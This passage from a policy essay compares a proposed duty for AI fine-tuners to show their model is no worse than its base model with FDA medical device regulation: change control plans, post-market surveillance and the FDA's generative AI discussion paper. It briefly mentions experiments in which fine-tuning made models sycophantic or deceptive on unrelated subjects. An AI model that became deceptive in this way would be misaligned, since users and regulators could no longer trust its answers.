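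A company that starts from a very truthful model also has to meet a higher standard under this comparison, as the earlier example of DeepSeek and Llama derivatives showed. A minimum standard would change some of these verdicts. Suppose three companies release medical chatbots, the margin is two points, and a regulator requires at least 80% of answers to be correct. For simplicity, the table uses the models' true accuracy and ignores chance.

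| Company | Base model | Derivative | Passes the comparison? | Meets the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 90% | No | Yes |
| B | 85% | 84% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 74% | 75% | Yes | No |

Under the duty as worded, only company A fails, although its patients get the fewest wrong answers. Company C passes with a chatbot that is wrong a quarter of the time. The duty could encourage companies to start from a weak model, because a weak model has less accuracy to lose and training on the product's subject may raise its score. Most companies want a good base model for commercial reasons, but those reasons do little to protect the customers of a company that is willing to use a weak one.

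If a model must meet a minimum standard as well as pass the comparison, company C fails too. It could complain that it didn't cause the errors and even reduced them slightly. But the company chose the base model and decided to sell medical advice with it, so it seems fair to hold the company responsible for the result.

Company A is the harder case. If the regulator requires both tests, patients lose access to the most accurate of the three chatbots. If it drops the comparison for any model above the minimum, a company could make an excellent model much worse without disclosing it. The regulator could instead make an exception, as it might for fiction models, if company A publishes its four-point loss and proves that the product's benefits outweigh it.

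A minimum standard wouldn't require more questions, because the same 2,000 answers can be used for both tests. A model would need to score about 81.7% for its 95% confidence interval to be entirely above 80%.

A minimum score of 80% is hard to interpret because it depends on how difficult the questions are. When the FDA compares glucose meters, the maker measures both against a validated laboratory instrument whose readings trace back to a recognised standard. The new meter only has to match the old one, but a regulator could also set a maximum error because the standard is fixed. With a set of questions, the same model might get 90% on an easy set and 60% on a hard one, and a regulator that often replaced its questions to stop them leaking would have to reset the minimum each time. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model suffers much less from this problem because both answer the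 same questions. Honesty scores are even harder to interpret because they also depend on how the test defines a belief.

A regulator could avoid this by choosing a reference model. An independent laboratory would keep a fixed copy of a model that experts consider good enough for a particular use. Every derivative sold for that use would have to be non-inferior to both the reference model and its own base model. If the test questions got harder, the reference model's score would fall too. In effect, the regulator, not the company, would choose one of the predicates, and it could replace the reference model with a better one as the technology improved.

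Somebody would still have to decide which models are good enough for which uses, and the history of performance standards suggests that a regulator who tried to do this for every use would never finish. It would be more realistic to start with a few uses where a wrong answer can injure someone, such as drug dosing, and to rely only on the comparison with the base model for the rest.

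## Change plans approved in advance

A comparison with the base model covers only the version tested. The electricity supplier will want to retrain its chatbot whenever tariffs change, and the duty requires a new test each time. Makers of medical software have a similar problem, and since the end of 2022 US law has let them get some changes authorised in advance.

According to the Congressional Research Service, a device maker must generally file a follow-on submission, such as a new 510(k), with the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining can easily have such an effect, since it may change the software's answer for any patient. A maker that wanted to retrain every three months would have to give the FDA at least 90 days' notice each time, so it would almost always be waiting for a review.

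### What the law allows

The FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in 2019, and Congress wrote it into the device statute as section 515C (*§ 360e–4* in the U.S. Code). A maker can submit a plan together with its device and, if the FDA authorises both, later carry out the changes in the plan without another submission. A device that goes through 510(k) must be safe and effective without the changes, so a maker can't get a poor device cleared by promising to improve it later. The device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes.

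FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the agency expects of a plan for devices that use AI. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025. The summary of the reissued version (FDA, 2025) lists the same three parts of a plan and doesn't mention any changes from the 2024 version. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the same routes to market and a similar flowchart and set of examples.

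### The three parts of a plan

A plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists each change the maker intends to make and the reason for it. The FDA recommends keeping this list short and limiting it to specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data from the same kind of patient, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving results for a group of patients on whom the maker previously had too little data. The maker must also state how often it expects to update the device, whether every customer will get the same update, and whether a person will approve each one. The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, but warns that these are more complex.

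The modification protocol sets out how the maker will carry out and check each change. It covers four subjects:

| Subject | What the maker has to explain |
|---|---|
| Data | Where new data will come from, and how the test data will stay separate from the training data |
| Retraining | What will trigger it, and which parts of the model may change |
| Performance evaluation | The measures, statistical tests and pass marks, all fixed in advance |
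| Updates | How users will get the new version and learn what changed, and how the maker will monitor it |

In the performance evaluation, the maker compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. The first comparison limits gradual decline, and the second protects earlier gains. Suppose the supplier's chatbot starts at 85% accuracy, rises to 90% over several updates, and may fall no more than two points below either version. The next version must then score at least 88%, so 84% would fail even though it is within two points of the original. A long series of small losses can't take the chatbot below 83%. A bad version still has a small chance of passing by luck.

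In the last part, the impact assessment, the maker compares the unmodified device with versions that each include one change, and sets out the benefits and risks. The maker then considers how the changes might affect one another and what would happen if all of them were made. Combined effects matter for fine-tuning too, since a friendlier tone and a set of new facts might each do little harm alone but more together.

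### A passed change and a failed one

One of the guidance's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen level and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan requires that false alarms fall significantly and that sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the software catches, be non-inferior to the original device's.

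The FDA uses letters in place of numbers, so suppose the original catches 90% of emergencies and the margin is three percentage points. After retraining, false alarms fall by a third, and the 95% interval for the change in sensitivity runs from a two-point loss to a one-point gain. The update passes, so the maker records the result, changes the label, tells hospitals and releases the new version without asking the FDA.

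If false alarms fall just as much but the interval runs from no loss to a loss of four points, the update fails, whatever the benefit to nurses. The FDA recommends that every plan commit the maker to recording such a failure and not releasing the change. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan itself, as might be the case with a corrupted data file.

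A change can also fall outside the plan because it makes the software better. In the FDA's example, the maker retrains the model and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this, but its plan contains no method for testing predictions, so it needs a new submission. A maker also needs a new submission if it can't follow its own protocol. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its plan. It needs a new submission even though the plan lists the change.

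The FDA calls it a deviation when a maker doesn't or can't follow its plan. Releasing an update that missed its pass mark would be a deviation. A deviation generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", so selling it is illegal, and the FDA can seize the product or seek a court injunction. Skipping a planned change or asking for a normal review instead isn't a deviation. The maker therefore isn't penalized for failing a test, as long as it keeps the failed version off the market.

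### A real update under a plan

Fibresolve is software that reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Its maker developed the second version under a plan that the FDA had authorised along with the first. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The study had authors from the company.

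The old version identified 34 of the 83 patients with the disease, and the new one identified 37. Among the 217 patients without it, the number of correct results rose from 188 to 191. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and the new one was right about eight of them. The 95% intervals ruled out a loss of more than 1.2 points in sensitivity or 0.5 points in specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears. The plan's margin was ten points, so the update passed easily.

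That margin is very wide. An update that lost nearly ten points of sensitivity would miss about a quarter of the patients whom the old version caught. The company based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for the old version's performance, which for sensitivity was ten points below the measured figure. The margin therefore reflects how uncertain the original study was rather than how many missed diagnoses patients could accept. Drug regulators would probably object to it for the reasons given earlier, but a fine-tuner with a small test set would be tempted to set a margin the same way.

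The plan also required the new version to meet the fixed targets set for the original, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. The duty has no such safeguard. Combining a comparison with a minimum standard would have caught company C in the earlier example.

The study of the original version used the same 300 patients. The company didn't train the new version on them, but it already knew how the old one had performed on them. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't an independent validation. Reusing the patients once probably did little harm, but by the tenth update the company would have learned much about which designs suit those particular patients. The FDA suggests that makers who reuse test data explain how they will prevent this.

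### Which version a later device must match

Once a maker starts changing a device under a plan, several versions exist, and a competitor might want to use the weakest as its predicate. Section 515C allows only the version that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan, to serve as the predicate.

Suppose every comparison allows a loss of two points, and the authorised device catches 90% of emergencies but its maker's updates bring this down to 88.5%. If a new device were compared with the updated version, it could catch as few as 86.5%, and its own updates could lower that further. Under the rule, it is compared with the original device and has to catch at least 88%. The rule makes sense because the FDA reviewed the original device and the update plan, but not the updated device.

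The starting point can still move if the maker later submits a device that includes the changes and the FDA clears it, because that device can then become a predicate. The FDA doesn't intend to re-examine whether each planned change was adequate, but it does expect a summary of the changes and of the device's current performance. Losses can therefore still build up over several clearances, though an FDA reviewer would at least see the current figures each time. The rule also has a drawback when updates improve a device, because a competitor then only has to match the older, worse version.

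The duty includes no step like clearance, since a fine-tuner tests its own model and publishes the result. It would therefore be safer to keep comparing new versions with the original release until a regulator or an independent laboratory has checked a later one.

### Few makers have used plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, examined how often device makers use these plans. It found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

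The letter calls this a possible "missed opportunity" and attributes the low numbers to "unidentified barriers". Companies with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, which suggests that the process isn't only for experts. The numbers may be low partly because the FDA didn't publish its final guidance until December 2024. Some makers may also not want to retrain a device that works.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, described some drawbacks of these plans in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, published in August 2026. A plan takes extra time to prepare, raises initial costs and may delay a product's launch. A maker that wants to revise its plan will probably need authorisation again. A company that sells in several countries also faces different rules in each, and some countries don't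 accept plans at all. IMDRF suggests that a maker worried about delay could launch the device first and submit the plan with its first change.

Makers also have to know what they will want to change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on a European Commission proposal to add such plans to EU device law, points out that makers of innovative AI devices often can't know this when they apply. The EU's AI Act already has a similar exception for changes defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how much detail the maker must give.

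Use of these plans seems to be growing. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of which the FDA had cleared in 2025. But outsiders can learn little about what the plans contain. The public documents averaged five on the review's eight-point scale, which was based on the FDA's guidance. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or specified how much decline would trigger retraining.

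IMDRF's document isn't binding, but it shows that regulators broadly agree on what a plan should contain. The plan it describes has the same three parts under slightly different names and keeps changes within the device's original intended use. The document also recommends that makers track the combined effect of their changes over time.

### A plan for the electricity supplier

Suppose the supplier's first chatbot has passed its test, and the supplier expects to retrain it twice a year. A plan modelled on the FDA's would start by listing the changes the supplier wants to make. The fine-tuning experiments showed a risk with each change, so each needs some test questions of its own.

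| Permitted change | Main risk | Extra questions |
|---|---|---|
| Train on recent customer conversations | Agreeing with customers who are wrong | Customers who insist on something false |
| Teach new tariffs and rules | New errors about older tariffs | Older tariffs with similar names |
| Make the tone friendlier | More errors when customers are upset | The same questions from worried and angry customers |

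The rest of the plan applies to every update:

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answering household customers' questions about bills, meters, refunds and simple faults |
| Outside the plan | A new purpose, a different base model, or retraining that nobody approves |
| Comparators | The base model and the version customers now use |
| Test | 3,200 questions on factuality and 3,200 on honesty, which an independent laboratory keeps secret |
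| Margin | Two points on each measure, against each comparator |
| Safety minimum | No dangerous answers to 300 questions about electrical faults |
| Attempts | Two for each update, both registered beforehand |
| Stop rule | After two failures, record the results, drop the update and keep the current version. After two dropped updates in a row, stop retraining until the regulator has approved a new plan |
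| Rollback | If a dangerous answer comes to light after release, restore the previous version within a day |
| Publication | The plan before the first update, and every result with its confidence interval |

The test needs more questions than in the earlier calculation because the model now has to pass four comparisons, two for factuality and two for honesty. With 3,200 questions on each measure, a model that is as good as both comparators has about an 80% chance of passing all four. This assumes that it differs from each comparator on 10% of questions and rarely declines to answer. Later versions will probably differ more from the base model. If they differ from it on 25% of questions, the test will need about 7,900 questions on each measure to give them the same chance of passing.

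The safety rule is stricter because a wrong answer about exposed wiring could kill someone. If the model gave no dangerous answers to 300 questions, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its answers to such questions are dangerous. But a model that gave a dangerous answer to one in a thousand questions would still pass about three times out of four.

If the supplier is limited to two attempts per update, a model two points worse has less than a 5% chance of getting through by luck. The main expense is writing the 6,400 questions, which would cost about $53,000 at the rates used earlier. To make leaks less damaging, the laboratory could replace a quarter of the questions before each update for about $13,000, which the supplier could probably afford.

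A device maker that writes a plan can skip later reviews. The supplier would gain less, because the duty as worded doesn't involve any reviews and the supplier would have to run the same tests with or without a plan. The plan would mainly help everyone else, because the supplier would have to choose the margin, the questions and the number of attempts before it knew how the new model performed. A regulator could also read one plan instead of judging whether each new test was fair.

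### Where the comparison with devices breaks down

A PCCP covers a maker's changes to its own FDA-authorised device. Most fine-tuners start from another developer's model, which no regulator has authorised, and they often download the weights without telling anyone. A plan therefore suits a fine-tuner's second version much better than its first. The step from the general model to the first chatbot needs a full comparison, but after that the fine-tuner has a tested product and can plan its updates.

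The purpose may change as well. A PCCP has to keep the device within its intended use, and *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that it isn't blanket permission for new uses or for replacing the model at will. Even a change of user can require a new submission. In another of the FDA's examples, a company whose software helps primary care doctors assess skin lesions wants to offer a version directly to patients. The software would look at the same features, but the company would need a new submission because its plan never considered the risks to patients using it alone. The diabetes company's change of purpose is larger than this one.

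Listing everything that might go wrong is also much harder for a chatbot. Fibresolve gives a yes-or-no result, so sensitivity and specificity describe most of what an update could damage. A chatbot can answer almost any question, and the experiments with insecure code showed that training on one subject can make a model deceptive about others. The FDA recommends that makers check for damage to functions they didn't mean to change, but this is far easier when a device has only a few functions. The supplier's plan would need some test questions unrelated to electricity, and even those could miss a problem nobody had thought to look for.

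Enforcement would be weaker too. A device maker follows its plan partly because selling a device that deviates from it is illegal and the FDA can take the product off the market. If a hobbyist uploads a fine-tuned model without a plan, a regulator may not know who made it, and removing the original file won't remove the copies. An upstream developer could still publish a standard plan with its weights, setting out suitable tests for common kinds of fine-tuning. Careless companies could ignore it, though careful ones might welcome it because it would save them much of the work of designing their own.

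## Surveillance after release, and generative AI devices

A change plan covers the updates that a maker expects to make, but not faults that nobody looked for before release, or a product that gets worse even though its maker hasn't changed it. Device law deals with these problems through post-market surveillance, which means collecting evidence about a product in use and acting on it. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices built on generative AI, asking for views on how to monitor them and whether stronger monitoring could make up for less testing before release.

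### Reports, ordered studies and recalls

A device maker must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its product may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. Doctors and patients may report problems but don't have to.

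Under section 522 of the device statute, the FDA can order a maker to study a device already on sale. The power covers Class II and Class III devices whose failure would be reasonably likely to seriously harm health, as well as some implants, life-supporting devices used outside hospitals, and devices that many children use. In 2011 the FDA ordered such studies from the makers of metal-on-metal hip implants, after many patients had already received them.

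In a recall, the maker either takes the product back or corrects it where it is, usually with an update if the product is software. A maker that corrects a product to reduce a risk to health must report it to the FDA within ten working days. The FDA can order a recall when there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, but it rarely does.

Two studies have examined how these instruments work for AI devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 FDA-authorised devices, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that many of the faults were there from the start. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studied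 a similar number of devices and found fewer than 1,000 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023, nearly all about a handful of products. It concluded that the system was not good enough to assess the safety of AI devices.

### Why false answers go unreported

Most of those devices read scans or take measurements, so a doctor can often find out later that the result was wrong. A chatbot's mistakes are harder to discover. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for an advisory committee, warns that false outputs may look authentic to users.

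Suppose the diabetes chatbot tells a patient that insulin left in a hot car for an afternoon is fine to use. Her blood sugar runs high for a week, but she blames her diet and doesn't report the chatbot. Even if she did complain, the company would have to decide whether one wrong answer was a malfunction. The reporting rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet the product's specifications or to perform as intended, and a chatbot that its maker expects to be right 85% of the time will give many wrong answers while working as expected.

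Reports are especially bad at revealing the kind of small loss that fine-tuning causes. Suppose the chatbot answers 50,000 questions a month, and a new version raises its error rate from 15% to 17%, adding 1,000 wrong answers a month. If users report one wrong answer in a thousand, reports rise from about 7.5 to 8.5 a month. A number that small varies randomly by two or three from month to month, so the company would need about five years of reports to have a good chance of noticing the change.

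For a chatbot, it would make more sense to require reports of error rates as well as single events. The company would regularly measure how often the chatbot's answers are wrong and report any rise larger than the margin. Someone would have to look for wrong answers, which is one of the subjects of the FDA's new paper.

### The FDA's discussion paper

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, asks the public 26 questions about risk, testing before release, monitoring afterwards and the general-purpose models inside these devices. It is neither guidance nor draft guidance. The agency states that the paper proposes no policy change and doesn't address whether existing law would allow the approaches it describes.

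Binding rules may be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and that the main guidance took years to follow. The law firm adds that the agency authorised its first change plans in 2020, before the law or the guidance existed. The first few generative devices to pass review could set a precedent in the same way.

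It isn't clear how many generative AI devices the FDA has authorised. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it had not yet authorised any, although UpDoc had said in June that its cleared insulin app used language models. The FDA's definition may explain the difference. Its 2024 paper used the term "generative AI device" for devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or function, and in UpDoc a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. If that is the reason, a product can use a language model to communicate with patients and still fall outside rules written for generative AI devices.

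The paper presents risk as a grid with two axes. One is how independently the software acts, from giving information without recommending anything, to directing the user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low on the grid. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital and advising a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin are both high, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make such advice less directive. The FDA is also considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for professionals, because patients are less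 able to check an answer.

The insulin example matches the diabetes company's product almost exactly. A chatbot that discusses the history of diabetes would be much lower on the grid, but the duty as worded would require the same test for both. A regulator could use a similar grid to require a smaller margin and more questions where a wrong answer is more dangerous.

It would first have to decide where each product belongs. Covington notes that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid fits the existing classes of device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asks for objective criteria with worked examples in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), and warns that sudden jumps in the requirements would encourage makers to design products around the boundaries instead of the risk. Conversations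 make it even harder to place a product. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions the FDA's concern that a chatbot may begin with general information and gradually become more directive.

### From benchmarks to patients

Nobody can test a generative device on every question a patient might ask. The FDA compares this to licensing doctors, who take exams and work under supervision but are not tested on every possible case. A device would first go through benchmarking, a large number of standard tests without patients, and then "clinical confirmation" in more realistic conditions.

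The paper proposes ten groups of benchmarks, and a maker would choose among them according to the product's purpose and risk. According to Innolitics, several cover problems that researchers have found after fine-tuning:

| Benchmark | What it would test | Possible damage from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Whether the device reassures people who need urgent help, or sends too many to hospital | A warm tone that plays down danger |
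| Staying within its purpose | Resistance to manipulation, including emotional manipulation, without refusing too much | Sycophancy, or a habit of declining questions |
| Calibration | False confidence about contested or outdated information | No longer admitting ignorance |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines and drug interactions | Forgotten facts |
| Reliability | Repeated questions, rewordings and long conversations | Losses that appear only with certain wording |

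The maker would fix the methods and pass marks in advance. The markers, whether people or a language model, would have to be independent of both the maker and the developer of the underlying model. The FDA is also considering whether independent organisations could run some of the tests and maintain the questions. These ideas would also suit a duty to show that a fine-tuned model is no worse than its base model, and shared questions would make that duty affordable.

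Clinical confirmation could take five forms. The maker could run the device on records of real patients, run it in a clinic with its outputs hidden from the staff, test it with actors trained to play patients, ask clinicians to judge how it handles real cases, or run a prospective study. The FDA doesn't expect every device to need a prospective study.

These methods would catch things that a list of questions misses. An actor playing a frightened patient can keep changing the subject or forget to mention a symptom, and the tester can see whether the chatbot asks about it. But the FDA hasn't worked out how large such studies should be. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, also notes that pass marks should follow from the maker's requirements for the product, and that the paper doesn't discuss how to write requirements for a device whose outputs vary.

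The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the comparison with doctors. It wants tests of particular tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and worries that a claim of general "competency" would imply humanlike ability. Testing particular tasks seems right for a fine-tuned model, since the experiments showed that a model can keep its medical knowledge and still become more likely to agree with a mistaken patient.

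### The finished product or the base model

Innolitics quotes the FDA as saying that the target of testing is "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", and not the foundation model on its own. This is the paper's most important idea for a fine-tuner. A foundation model is a general model that companies adapt for many purposes, so it is often the base model. Good scores for the foundation model wouldn't excuse the maker from testing its own product.

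The duty would also require a test of the version that the company releases, but it would judge the result differently. The FDA's approach asks whether the product is good enough for its purpose, while the duty asks whether fine-tuning has made the model worse. Each can miss a problem that the other would catch:

| Problem | Test of the finished product | Comparison with the base model |
|---|---|---|
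| The app's prompt makes the chatbot flatter patients | Can catch it | Misses it if the test leaves out the prompt |
| The app takes answers from an outdated leaflet | Can catch it | Misses it if the test leaves out the leaflet |
| The base model was already poor | Can catch it | Misses it |
| An excellent model loses ten points but still reaches the pass mark | Misses it | Can catch it |
| The model becomes less truthful about subjects unrelated to the product | Will probably miss it | Can catch it if the questions cover those subjects |

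The choice of standard makes the fourth problem more likely. Where a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". A device built on a model much better than the median clinician could lose much of that advantage and still pass.

The diabetes company could get most of the benefits of both approaches by running the base model in its own app, with the same prompt and documents, and asking both versions the same questions. The fine-tuned version's score would show whether the product is good enough, and the difference between the two scores would show the effect of fine-tuning. The company would need to check that the prompt also works for the base model, which would otherwise look worse than it is.

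This would also close part of the gap for prompts, because a company that changed only the prompt would still have to test the finished product if it were a medical device. Neither rule would cover a general chatbot with the same prompt, since the FDA has no authority over it and the duty applies only to changed weights.

### Checking a product in use

The paper describes a few ways to monitor a device after release. The maker could repeat the benchmarks from time to time, independent clinicians could review a sample of real conversations, and software could check for drift, a gradual change in performance.

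Repeating the benchmarks comes closest to a non-inferiority test. The results from before release serve as a baseline, and a changed device is tested again on the same abilities. Innolitics says the repeat tests use the pass marks set before release. If the pass mark was 80% and the chatbot originally scored 92%, a new version could score 81% and pass despite losing 11 points. A margin measured from the original score would prevent that, as it does in the FDA's change plans.

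An advantage of clinician review is that it uses questions patients really ask. At three minutes per answer, reviewing 500 answers takes 25 hours, which most companies with a medical product could afford every month. But a rise in the error rate doesn't prove that the model has become worse. If a news report about a new drug prompts thousands of people to ask about it, the chatbot may make more mistakes because the questions are harder. The company could check by giving the same questions to the previous version.

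Software that monitors for drift is cheap and can run all the time. It might detect that the chatbot has started to write shorter answers or decline fewer questions. Such changes often accompany a loss of accuracy, as in the warmth experiments, but they don't show which answers are false. A model with fixed weights can also become less accurate without changing its behaviour, for example when doctors adopt a new dosing guideline and the model keeps repeating the old one.

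The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. One language model could check every answer from another, which no team of clinicians could manage. But if both models had learned the same false claim, the supervisor would approve the error every time, so clinicians would still need to check a sample of the answers it approved.

### When the supplier changes the model

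Many products send each question to a model on another company's servers. That company can change the model, which may change the product's answers even though the product's maker has done nothing. According to the FDA, generative devices may rely on models that are "meant to change rapidly and often" and that aren't medical devices themselves.

Current rules handle unannounced supplier changes badly. Lenz explains that, under the FDA's quality regulation for device makers, a design change triggers new testing after release. A maker that doesn't know about the supplier's change has no reason to retest. Question 24 of the discussion paper is about how makers should detect and evaluate such changes. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls among the possible answers, and Innolitics advises makers to negotiate advance notice and the right to stay on a fixed version of the model.

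A contract only helps if the supplier keeps to it, so the maker also needs its own test. In 2024 the Innolitics article asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to detect an unannounced change. That depends on the number of questions in the test. If the diabetes company used 200 questions and a tenth of the answers normally changed between runs, it would probably notice a sudden drop of more than six points but miss a drop of two. It would also get about nine false alarms a year by chance.

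With 2,000 questions, the company could detect a two-point drop for about $25 a night at the rates used earlier. Weekly tests might be enough for a less dangerous product. But each test sends all the questions to the supplier's servers, so the company would have to replace the questions regularly in case they ended up in training data.

Once a maker has detected a change, someone has to decide whether it may keep selling the product. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering a range of controls, from having the maker record some changes in its own quality system to requiring the agency's permission beforehand for others. A change plan could cover some expected changes. A maker can't get permission beforehand if its supplier has already switched everyone to the new model, which is a strong argument for requiring a fixed model version in high-risk products.

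A fine-tuner who downloads the weights avoids the problem, because the weights stay the same until the fine-tuner changes them. But if a company fine-tunes through a supplier's interface and the supplier retires the base model, the company may have to fine-tune a new one and release what is really a different product. The duty would require the company to compare this product with the new base model, but customers need to know whether it is worse than the product it replaces. The company should therefore test it against both the new base model and the old product. To do so, it has to save the old product's answers to the test questions before the supplier retires the old base model.

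The FDA also suggests that developers of foundation models could give it confidential information in a voluntary "master file". With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its application without seeing what is in it. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this with a capsule maker telling the regulator, but not the drug company, what is in its capsules. The file might describe the training data, known failures in health care and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Having a file wouldn't mean that the FDA had approved the model for any use.

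Master files could help with a comparison too. A developer could include its model's scores on a hidden set of questions, and the regulator could check a fine-tuner's results against them. But the FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. A developer with thousands of customers in other industries may not think it worth the trouble for a few device makers.

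### Less testing before release, more afterwards

The FDA asks in the paper whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device before release if the maker promised stronger monitoring afterwards. This is the paper's most disputed idea.

In an article, Innolitics strongly supports this, and the article's author proposed it to an FDA advisory committee in November 2024. Innolitics argues that a study before release examines one version of a model in one group of people, months before anyone buys it, and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring, it argues, covers real patients and continues as the product changes. Innolitics sells help with both testing and applications, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its argument about cost deserves an answer.

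The FDA has begun a limited experiment of this kind. Its TEMPO pilot programme lets some companies collect data from patients while exempt from the usual requirement for authorisation before sale, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. The results could show whether companies do the monitoring they promise and whether it leads them to fix problems.

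Lenz, who advises device makers at a law firm, is more doubtful. Earlier FDA guidance said that data collected after release could sometimes settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She also thinks that stronger controls after release may require new legal powers. Without them, a company could enter the market more easily, but the FDA would have limited means to enforce the controls expected in return.

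Some companies would prefer no new requirements for monitoring the performance of AI devices after release. The industry group AdvaMed called for the FDA to rely on existing quality rules and warned against "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements", MedTech Dive reports. Hospitals worry about who would do the monitoring. In comments described by 24x7, the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and pointed to a lack of resources, particularly in rural hospitals.

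The same disagreements returned when the FDA invited comments on the discussion paper. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments by the deadline of 19 October 2026, with widely varying advice. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own products, which is also the main argument for making fine-tuners test theirs. The discussion paper is largely consistent with this view, since it makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring, with possible roles for clinicians, hospitals and insurers, according to MedTech Dive.

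Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the attention to monitoring because current standards are too loose. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, but has found that this is "not always happening". Her comments support more monitoring, but they don't justify less testing.

To see how the trade could harm patients, suppose clinicians review 500 of the diabetes chatbot's 50,000 answers each month, and the company knows the old version was wrong 15% of the time. The table shows roughly how long the clinicians would need for an 80% chance of detecting that a new version is worse, and how many extra wrong answers patients would get in the meantime.

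| Increase in error rate | Answers to review | Time needed | Extra wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,600 | 5 months | 5,200 |
| 5 points | 430 | 26 days | 2,100 |
| 10 points | 110 | 7 days | 1,100 |

The smallest loss does the most damage because it takes so long to find. A comparison with the base model would probably have kept versions with the two larger losses, and most versions with the smallest one, from reaching patients. It would have cost about $2,700 if the questions already existed. The case for the trade rests on the expense of clinical studies, so it is much weaker for a test this cheap. It would be reasonable to let some companies postpone a large study with patients until after release, but not to let them skip the comparison.

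### What a company needs in order to monitor

The diabetes company runs its chatbot on its own servers, so it can log every conversation. Each entry has to record the model version and the prompt as well as the question and answer, because otherwise nobody can tell which update caused a problem. The conversations also contain private medical information, and patients may object to strangers reading them. The company could remove names before review, but a detailed account of an illness can sometimes still identify a person.

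The company also needs a way to contact its users. Restoring the previous version stops new mistakes but doesn't correct the advice the chatbot has already given. If the company discovers that the updated chatbot has been giving the wrong storage instructions for insulin, it can search the log for everyone who received them and send a correction. This is easy in an app with accounts but almost impossible on an anonymous website.

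Finally, somebody must be able to withdraw the product and must decide before release when to do so. A company with thousands of satisfied users will be tempted to wait for more evidence, and the table shows how many wrong answers a few months of waiting can produce. A fixed rule, such as restoring the old version when the measured error rate rises by more than the margin, makes delay harder.

The duty as worded requires none of this. It could require companies that run a model themselves to monitor it, since they already have access to the conversations and can change the product within hours. A fine-tuner who only publishes weights usually has no logs, doesn't know who the users are and can't recall the copies, so the test before release may be the only check the fine-tuner makes.

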